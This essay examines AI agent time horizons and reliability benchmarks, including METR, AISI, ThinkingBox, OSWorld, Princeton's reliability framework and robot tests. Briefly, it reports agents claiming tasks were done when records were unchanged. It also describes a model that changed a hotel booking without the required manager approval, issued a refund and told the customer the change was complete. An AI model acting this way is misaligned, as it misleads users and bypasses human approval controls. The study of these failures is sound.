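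### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord no longer thinks agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao quotes him as concluding that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment for an agent that has not failed yet. Ord based this conclusion on Weibull curves, which fit best with κ below 1.

Zhao shows that a horizon curve cannot establish this, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. As task length increases from zero to one hour, average success falls from 100% to about 75%. Between 10 and 11 hours, it falls only from 46.7% to 46.4%, because the agent already fails almost all tasks in the harder half. The failure rate seems to drop from 25% an hour to less than 1%, although it is constant on every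 task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao compares the curve for one success with the curve for two successes in a row. Under assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data, the distance between the curves indicates whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task. For five leading models on METR's original suite, Zhao rejects both a constant and a falling rate. On the January suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

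Zhao also offers a less surprising reason for the apparent rise, which is that human time may be only a loose measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Telling the two explanations apart would take experiments that vary the length of the same task. The distinction matters to developers trying to prevent failures, because a falling rate would put most of the risk at the start of a task, whereas a mixture would put it in particular kinds of task.

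### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost everything in it. The lengths of the longest tasks were also the least certain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the suite.

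*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports results on a new suite with more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the doubling time of about seven months in the first version of METR's chart.

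If a working week means 40 hours and refers to the 50% horizon, which is METR's usual headline figure, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours under the half-life model, 4 hours under the logistic curve with β = 0.6, and about 7 hours using GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a much higher 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This figure is extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and Naam argues that such extrapolations far exceed the horizons OpenAI and Google find on their own work. It is also hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of one working week, because GPT-5's ratio of 50% to 80% horizons would imply a 50% horizon of about 146 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks.

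The models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, but that is evidently still some way from an evaluation METR would use. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

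These results limit what we can conclude from a week-long horizon. The original measure requires tasks that a program can score, and companies can also use reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks. METR had already found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check.

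### Is 50% too low a bar?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected that a 50% success rate doesn't show that an AI can do a task dependably. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and it argues that horizons at higher success rates should follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

This answers questions about the speed of progress well. In the logistic formula, the horizon at success rate p is h multiplied by a factor that depends only on p and β. If β stays the same from one model to the next, the horizons at all success rates double at the same pace.

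But Marcus's objection also concerns the level, where the gap is large. The table below shows how long the 80% and 99% horizons would take to reach today's 50% horizon if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and the shape of the curve does not change.

| Curve | Delay for 80% | Delay for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 6 months | 22 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 12 months | 40 months |

On these assumptions, a business that needs 99% success would wait about two to three years longer than the headline figure suggests. A researcher who can check results and discard the failures could use the agent now.

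Requiring a model to succeed repeatedly on the same task shortens its time horizon only moderately. Zhao reports an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who calculated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four runs. Across models, this length was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A 16-hour horizon would shrink to nearly seven hours.

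If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, each of the four runs would need an 84% chance of success. The half-life model would then give a horizon of four hours, and the logistic curve with β = 0.6 would give only one hour. The measured loss is smaller because an agent that solves a task once tends to solve it again. Users still can't depend on the agent if they don't know in advance which tasks it solves consistently.

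### Have the 50% and 80% trends diverged?

METR's argument about higher success rates depends on the 50% and 80% time horizons growing at similar rates, and at times they have seemed to diverge. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose by about half, from 92 to 137 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by about a quarter, from 20 to 25 minutes. When the gap was wider for some later models, observers suggested that models were learning to do longer tasks without becoming more reliable on shorter ones.

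The evidence for a lasting difference between the growth rates of the 50% and 80% horizons is weak. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. The 50% horizon grew at about the same pace over that period. In November 2025, AISI estimated that its own cyber horizons were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80%.

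METR fits a separate slope for each model, which allows the gap between that model's 50% and 80% horizons to vary. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version, first tried at METR, in which all models share one slope, so the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. The shared slope predicted results left out of the fit better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. This also suggests that much of the apparent variation in slope is noise. The slopes may still differ, and a small difference that hardly affects the 80% horizon could be important at 99%.

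### Equal steps in human time

The logistic curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data, and fitted it to results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the January suite.

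Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost linearly outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's. METR had tried splines without success, but it had fitted a separate one for each AI, while they used one shape for all.

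For current models, the 50% horizon is far above the flat region, so the finding mainly changes how to interpret older progress, such as the years when horizons rose from 4 minutes to 15. The finding matters more at high success rates, because GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in the flat region, as are several of the hypothetical 99% horizons for a 16-hour agent. If the success rate is almost the same on 2-minute tasks as on 30-minute tasks, a slight change in that rate can move the horizon by a factor of 15.

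When tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which the agent completes 80% of all tasks or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a typical one. Zhao cites work by Moss (2026) in which switching between these definitions changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which comes from plotting the fitted horizons against release dates. But exponential growth in how long the tasks take humans need not mean exponential growth in ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Horizons can show that models now complete much longer tasks of this kind, but not that the latest doubling was as large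 an advance as the one before.

### How uncertain are the human times?

METR's fit treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few people or an expert's guess. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and included the uncertainty in these times, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.

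A systematic error could change the horizons more. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. The 16-hour agent's horizon could be as low as 7 hours or as high as 37. The doubling time would hardly change, because multiplying all horizons by the same number moves the trend line without altering its slope. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

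METR measures a task's length by averaging the times of successful human attempts only, so someone who spends ten hours on a task and gives up does not make it count as longer. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long compared with those of professionals who already know their project, and using those professionals' times would shorten the horizons.

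ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the trend. If METR did this, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons would be too low by a larger factor for the newest models than for older ones. Progress would then have been faster than METR's chart shows.

### Cyber horizons that need a token cap

AISI caps every run at 2.5 million tokens when it measures cyber time horizons. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and the longest takes an expert about 12 hours. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because estimating the task length at which success drops to 80% requires some tasks that the agent fails.

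AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth in every run. For such models, the suite can give a rough lower bound on the time horizon, but it can't show the task length at which their success begins to fall.

With the cap in place, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had horizons well above the trend. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, so its human times have the same weaknesses as METR's.

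A time horizon measured under a token cap is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it measures two abilities at once. A new model can raise it by solving harder tasks or by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would not be bound by that cap.

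## What repeated runs show about agents

METR runs each task six times, but a time horizon pools the results, so it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed again at a task it has already done. To measure this, researchers ran several experiments in 2026 in which agents attempted each task between three and 20 times. The tasks covered office work, everyday computer use and coding. In every experiment, agents often failed at tasks they could do, but researchers disagree about whether newer agents are more reliable.

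### Twenty runs of 507 office tasks

Microsoft built ThinkingBox to test agents that handle business requests. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one task in which a traveller wants a quiet hotel room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. An agent can say it has done this while the booking's list of special requests is still empty. ThinkingBox therefore compares the final database with the correct one, and any missing, wrong or extra change fails the run. For 30 tasks, a language model also checks one point in the agent's final message.

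In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 benchmark tasks. The tasks are set at five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel firm, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. Another language model played the customer, and every run started from a fresh copy of the records.

| Model | Pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
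|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

The paper reports a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, but the standard estimator gives 13.4%. Li, Ko and colleagues used the (c/n)^k shortcut because the standard estimator gives zero to every task with fewer than 20 successes. The shortcut gives 36% credit to a task that the model passed in 19 of 20 runs. The table therefore counts only the tasks that each model passed every time. For Claude Opus 5, this count matches the published figure.

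Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, its average success rate of 66.5% would give it a 0.665^20, or 0.03%, chance of passing any given task 20 times in a row, and we would expect it to do so on none of them. It failed another 106 tasks in every run. Its results varied on only 160 tasks, just under a third of the benchmark, and it succeeded about 60% of the time on those. Kimi-K3's results varied on 408 tasks.

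The average scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by less than the margin of error. But GPT-5.4 solved more tasks at least once, while Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every run. Someone who can spot a failed run and start again would do better with GPT-5.4, or with Kimi-K3, which failed all 20 runs on only 31 tasks. A company that cannot check the results would do better with Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

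Failed runs are often hard to spot. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 67% ended normally after the agent had changed some records, with no error message from its last tool call. Anyone who read only the end of these conversations would probably have thought the work was done.

With 20 runs per task, even rare faults in the test matter. If something outside the agent's control spoiled 1% of runs, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks. ThinkingBox counts server errors as failures, and its simulated customer sometimes invents facts. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of the customer's replies as containing invented facts, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The judges flagged 10.4% of the customer's replies to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Opus 5, so faults in the test may explain part of the gap between these models. In other ways,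 the simulated customer is easier to deal with than a real one, because it stays polite, never changes its mind and doesn't misremember its details.

### Why computer-use agents fail on a repeat

Computer-use agents work with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested them on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop and web software. One agent, running GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). Its results therefore varied from run to run on about 42% of the tasks.

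The researchers considered three possible causes: randomness, unclear instructions, and agents approaching the same task in different ways. They tried to remove each cause in turn and ran every task three times under each condition.

To remove randomness, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made the model always take the most likely token and changed the server software so that load could not affect the arithmetic. They could do this only with three smaller open models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. They suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt to small, unexpected differences on the screen. Even without random sampling, OpenCUA's pass^3 was about eight points below its pass@1, so something else varied between runs.

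Differences in what the computer displays may be one reason an agent's results vary between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs, fell from 61.2% to 55.7% after cosmetic changes to the screen that did not affect the task. The changes had no statistically clear effect on GPT-5 or Kimi K2.5.

Unclear instructions mattered more. Many OSWorld tasks permit several reasonable readings, but the grading program accepts only one. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader required. In separate tests, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry a failed task up to five times. The table also includes an experiment with plans. All figures are pass^3.

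| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation of what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

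For GPT-5 and Claude, one run with clear instructions did at least as well as several retries with unclear ones. Part of the gain from clearer instructions came from a higher success rate rather than more consistent results across runs. GPT-5's pass@1 rose by 10.5 points and its pass^3 by 12.2. Kimi's pass@1 rose by 4.7 points but its pass^3 by only 2.5, so it succeeded more often without becoming much more reliable on any one task.

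These figures are probably close to the most that clearer instructions can achieve, because the researchers had read the grading program. A real user knows what they want but may not realise which detail the agent will misunderstand. The retries also depend on oracle feedback. An agent that asks a question when it is unsure would be a more practical remedy, but this experiment did not test one.

For the third cause, the researchers collected several runs of each task, had a model work out what went right and wrong, and gave the agent a plan based on these lessons. This helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude worse at first. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues think Claude got worse because it often solves tasks with code, making changes that the reviewing model could not see. The method suits a task that someone repeats every week, but it requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. When the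 agent wrote a plan before trying the task, it did little or no better than the ordinary agent.

### How noisy is a single benchmark score?

Most published scores come from one run per task, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such scores vary by chance. They tested three coding models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

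For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same harness and settings. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's average in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

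The standard deviation of a single score was often around 1.5 points. If two agents' scores both vary this much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2) and must exceed about 4.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Averaging ten runs of each agent lowers this threshold to about 1.3 points. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from single runs, which could easily be luck.

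A benchmark score still varies far less between runs than an agent's result on a single task, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. On a benchmark of 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points instead of 1.5, and someone who gives an agent just one task gets no averaging at all.

### What happens as tasks get longer

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents become less reliable on longer tasks. They wrote 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, and divided them into four groups by how long a person would need. Ten open models tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the simpler harness, average pass@1 fell as tasks got longer.

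| Human time | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

The decline depended heavily on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for each completed part of a task. From the shortest tasks to the longest, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Human time was a poor guide to how much could go wrong, because some document tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while coding tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

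The test's limits may explain some of the decline in coding. A run ended once the agent had read 120,000 tokens. If the limit counts tokens again each time the agent rereads them, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the agent reaches the limit in 15 steps. That would be plenty for the document tasks but would stop many of the long coding tasks early.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same small risk, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to build on it. They illustrate this with two of the weaker models, assuming that the second group of tasks takes twice as many steps as the first, and the third group four times as many. But when length is measured in human time, the averages in the table show success falling more slowly than a constant risk would predict. An agent that succeeds on 76.3% of 5-minute tasks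 and keeps failing at the same rate per minute would complete only 0.15% of 2-hour tasks, whereas the ten models averaged 52% on tasks at least that long.

Tasks of different lengths also differ in other ways, so it helps to lengthen a task without otherwise changing it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with nine models and several families of tasks. The models succeeded less often as the number of steps grew, except on tasks that were trivial for them. A short test can easily miss this decline, because an agent that does well on 8-step tasks can do badly on 32-step ones.

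To test a possible remedy, the second harness in the study by Khanal and colleagues let the agent save notes and showed them to it at every step. On long tasks, the notes did not improve the partial-credit score of any of the ten models, and they lowered it for several. Writing and rereading notes uses steps and tokens, which were already scarce in this test, so notes might still help an agent with a larger budget.

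### Princeton's four parts of reliability

All these experiments measure reliability by whether runs succeed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton argue that this is too narrow. They borrowed their four-part framework from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

| Part | What it measures | Trend in newer models |
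|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, actions and cost | Little progress |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, new data formats and reworded requests | Already high for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Partly better |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does | Fewer violations |

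Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and the airline tasks of τ-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Every agent tried each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time.

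The agents handled broken tools well but were often sensitive to wording. An agent might succeed when asked to "cancel my subscription" but fail when asked to "end my plan". The agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was. Newer models are better calibrated: when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But if an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. The agents' ability to separate successes from failures by confidence improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

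The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is left out of the average, which could hide a rare disaster. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA.

### Has reliability improved?

AISI's results seem more favourable. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models succeed more consistently on tasks they can complete. The two findings differ partly because they are based on different definitions, tasks and budgets.

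Princeton and AISI define consistency differently. For a task with success rate p, Princeton's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². If three successive models succeed at a task 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, their outcome consistency is 64%, 0% and 64%, so the last model scores no higher than the first. AISI's measure is the success rate itself, which rises from 10% to 90% as long as the task counts as within reach for each model.

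An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by Princeton's definition. In the ThinkingBox experiment, MiniMax M2.5 failed every run on 504 of the 507 tasks, which would give it an outcome consistency of at least 99%. GPT-5.4's could not be higher than 88%. Rabanser and colleagues chose a measure that does not reward accuracy, which is defensible because a company can keep an agent away from tasks that it always fails. But the measure makes it less surprising that they found smaller models to be often at least as consistent as larger ones, since some small models may score well by failing more consistently. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

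The ThinkingBox results allow a comparison of the two approaches on the same runs. Dividing pass@1 by pass@20 gives a model's success rate on the tasks it passed at least once, which is close to AISI's measure. The share of tasks with the same result in all 20 runs, pass or fail, is closer to Princeton's.

| Model | Success rate on tasks it passed at least once | Tasks with the same result every time |
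|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 31% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 19% |
| Kimi-K3 | 61% | 20% |

From o3-pro to GPT-5.6 Sol, the first measure more than doubled while the second fell. Between the two Kimi models, the first rose by 16 points and the second hardly changed. The same data can therefore show a large improvement or none, depending on which definition is used.

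Princeton's overall score shrinks the difference further. Outcome consistency is one of three parts of consistency, which is one of three parts of the total, so it makes up a ninth of the overall score. If it rose from 50% to 80%, the total would rise by only 3.3 points. The other parts of consistency lower an agent's score for reaching the right result by a different route or at a different cost. Those differences matter to an auditor, but less to a customer who wants a correct refund. Robustness to tool faults and new formats was already near its maximum for most models.

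The choice of tasks probably matters too, but there is less evidence for this. AISI found the clearest gains on cyber and coding tasks with exact checkers, while Princeton found the least progress on GAIA's open-ended questions. Princeton's τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so a single task changing from variable to consistent can raise outcome consistency by almost four points.

Budgets favour AISI's agents, which had millions of tokens per run and needed only one of many submitted answers to be correct. A τ-bench agent that refunds the wrong amount cannot try again. ThinkingBox doesn't allow second submissions either, yet success on reachable tasks still rose there, so extra attempts cannot fully explain the difference.

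The definition seems to explain more than the other two. Newer agents do succeed more often at tasks they can do at all, but Princeton measured a broader profile, which also includes the agent's route, its costs and its knowledge of its own failures, and found that this profile improved much less. The caption for Princeton's main chart goes further and calls reliability "an industry-wide plateau". GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which were not among Princeton's 15 models, scored much higher than their predecessors on both measures in the table. These scores come from a single benchmark, but they suggest that the plateau may already have ended for this kind of work.

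### Training agents to succeed every time

Princeton's *Key Findings* suggests that consistency has improved little because developers have not yet explicitly targeted it. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes one way Microsoft has tried to train for it. Microsoft used ThinkingBox's database check as the reward for reinforcement learning, so a run earned a reward only if the agent left all the records correct.

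In one of the benchmark's tasks, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of training, it left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20 runs.

Across the benchmark, pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 runs rose from 38 to 107. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026) points out that the number it passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Similarly, reinforcement learning in mathematics mostly made models succeed more often at problems they could already solve. A business that gets one try per customer gains much more from the added reliability than it loses from the narrower range, though the narrower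 range is a drawback for someone with hundreds of tries.

Microsoft's choice of training tasks probably contributed to this pattern. The company ran the untrained model on a larger set of tasks and kept 187 with mixed results, leaving out those the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Training on such tasks can turn occasional success into regular success, but it offers little practice on anything the model cannot do yet.

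None of the training tasks were in the benchmark, but it is unclear how different they were. PyTorchKR notes that Microsoft's announcement described the benchmark as a different kind of work from the training tasks, while the documentation published with the code said both came from the same business domains. If the documentation is right, the result is less informative about a company whose work looks nothing like ThinkingBox. Even on the benchmark, the trained model failed at least once on 400 of the 507 tasks.

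## Time limits, retries and human help in robot tests

Before each ThinkingBox run, software restored the invented company's records. In a robot test, a person usually has to reset the scene, for example by putting a mug back, straightening a towel and checking that nothing has rolled off the table. This makes repeated runs slow and expensive, so most robot success rates are based on only a few runs. These rates also depend on the time limit, the starting scene and how much people helped.

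The robots in these tests use models that turn camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements of an arm and gripper. Robotics researchers call such a model a policy, and they call a run an episode or a rollout.

### How long the robot may keep trying

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute (TRI) tested some tasks both on real robots and in simulation. The policies were better at turning a mug the right way up on real robots, even though less can go wrong in simulation. The simulation stopped after a fixed time, even if the robot had almost finished, while a person decided when to end the real runs. When the team cut the real runs off at the simulation's time limit, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

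The time limit can also affect which model looks best. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four models that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another with the same robot arm. The table shows how three of them ranked on three measures.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of placing an item within 30 seconds | GR00T (51%) | OpenPI (47%) | ACT (44%) |
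| Speed relative to a human operator, with a penalty for failures | OpenPI (13.8%) | GR00T (13.3%) | ACT (10.5%) |
| Chance of beating the human operator's time on an item | ACT (13.4%) | OpenPI (10.0%) | GR00T (9.5%) |

The differences between OpenPI and GR00T could be due to chance, but ACT was more likely than either to place an item very quickly, and it lost more time on the items that went badly. The human operator, controlling the same arm remotely, was still about seven times as fast as the best model.

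*LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, publishes the success rate for every possible deadline instead of just one. A factory can then look up the rate for its own deadline, whether its conveyor delivers a part every four seconds or every six.

### When retries are a real skill

A robot that misses a grasp can often open its gripper and try again in the same episode, which counts as a success if the second grasp works. This resembles pass@k, except that the robot has to detect the missed grasp itself and continue from wherever the failed attempt left things. In pass@k, each run starts fresh, and someone else may have to identify the one that worked.

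Let q be the chance that a single grasp works, and r the chance that after a failed grasp the robot notices and can still reach the object. Suppose both stay the same from one grasp to the next, and there is no time limit. The robot either succeeds at once, with probability q, or is back where it started, with probability (1 − q)r. Its chance S of eventually succeeding is therefore S = q + (1 − q)r × S, which gives:

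S = q / (1 − (1 − q)r)

| Success rate of one grasp | No recovery (r = 0) | r = 50% | r = 90% | Average grasps per item at r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 98% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 81% | 2.7 |

A clumsy robot that recovers well can therefore score slightly higher than a precise one that never recovers (81% against 80%). The clumsy robot may be just as useful in a home, where a few extra seconds rarely matter, but it would miss most of the parts on a fast conveyor.

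A success after retries deserves full credit if the robot detects its own failures, the test allows no more time than the real job, and a failed grasp does no lasting damage, such as breaking a glass. Arkhangelskiy makes a similar distinction. An item that lands outside the workspace counts as one the robot will never finish, while an item the robot was still attempting when time ran out counts only as unfinished.

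Reporting missed grasps separately also helps. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that develops general-purpose robot models, published figures from Weave Robotics, whose robots fold laundry at a San Francisco laundromat. Weave counts how often per load a robot misses two or more grasps in a row, and how often a remote worker has to step in. Including Weave's data in the model's initial training reduced these repeated misses by 42% and the interventions by 50%.

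### Credit for part of a task

TRI mainly tested whether training a robot on many tasks helps it with a particular one. The team trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from hundreds of tasks, then trained them further on a single task. It compared these with policies trained only on that task. The comparison used 1,800 real trials, usually 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The evaluators did not know which policy they were testing, and the order was random. To give every policy the same starting scenes, they moved the objects until the live camera image matched a stored one.

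The policies with broader training did better overall. On setting a breakfast table, the policy trained only on that task never succeeded. The policy with broader training got further, even with only 15% of the demonstrations for that task.

"Got further" refers to a second score, the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. This score helps researchers tell a policy that nearly succeeds from one that does nothing, but it is easy to misread. A robot that always completes four of five steps and then fails scores 80%, even though it is useless to a customer who needs finished tables. A robot that finishes the whole task in 80% of episodes and does nothing in the rest gets the same score.

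Even the ordinary success rates in this study are weak evidence of how often such robots would succeed at work. The team made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to see there. The team notes that it could have raised or lowered the rates by changing how much the starting positions varied. The comparison between policies is much stronger evidence because the trials were blind and randomised.

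People also had to judge whether each run had succeeded. Separate reviewers checked about 27% of the real runs and disagreed with 2.3% of the success labels. That much disagreement matters little for a policy that succeeds half the time, but it would make it impossible to tell a 99% success rate from 99.9%.

### Who chooses the starting scene

In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy varied the positions of an external camera and the bin that received the items. When both were on the same side of the workspace, GR00T completed 57.8% of its work and OpenPI 51.1%. When they were on opposite sides, OpenPI completed 45.0% and GR00T 35.6%. A human worker would hardly notice this change, but a developer who tested only one arrangement could have ranked either model first, depending on the arrangement.

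In *RoboArena* (2025), each evaluator picks a task and a setting, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and says which they prefer. The project combined these preferences into a ranking of seven policies. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a later evaluation project, reports that RoboArena collected 612 comparisons at seven universities and research institutions. RoboArena's ranking agreed better with exhaustive testing than conventional tests at a single site did.

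Free choice makes it harder for a developer to tune a policy to the test, but it also makes it difficult to isolate the effect of a single change. All the comparisons used the same type of robot. The top-ranked policy may still be unreliable, since a policy can win most of its comparisons by failing less badly than the others.

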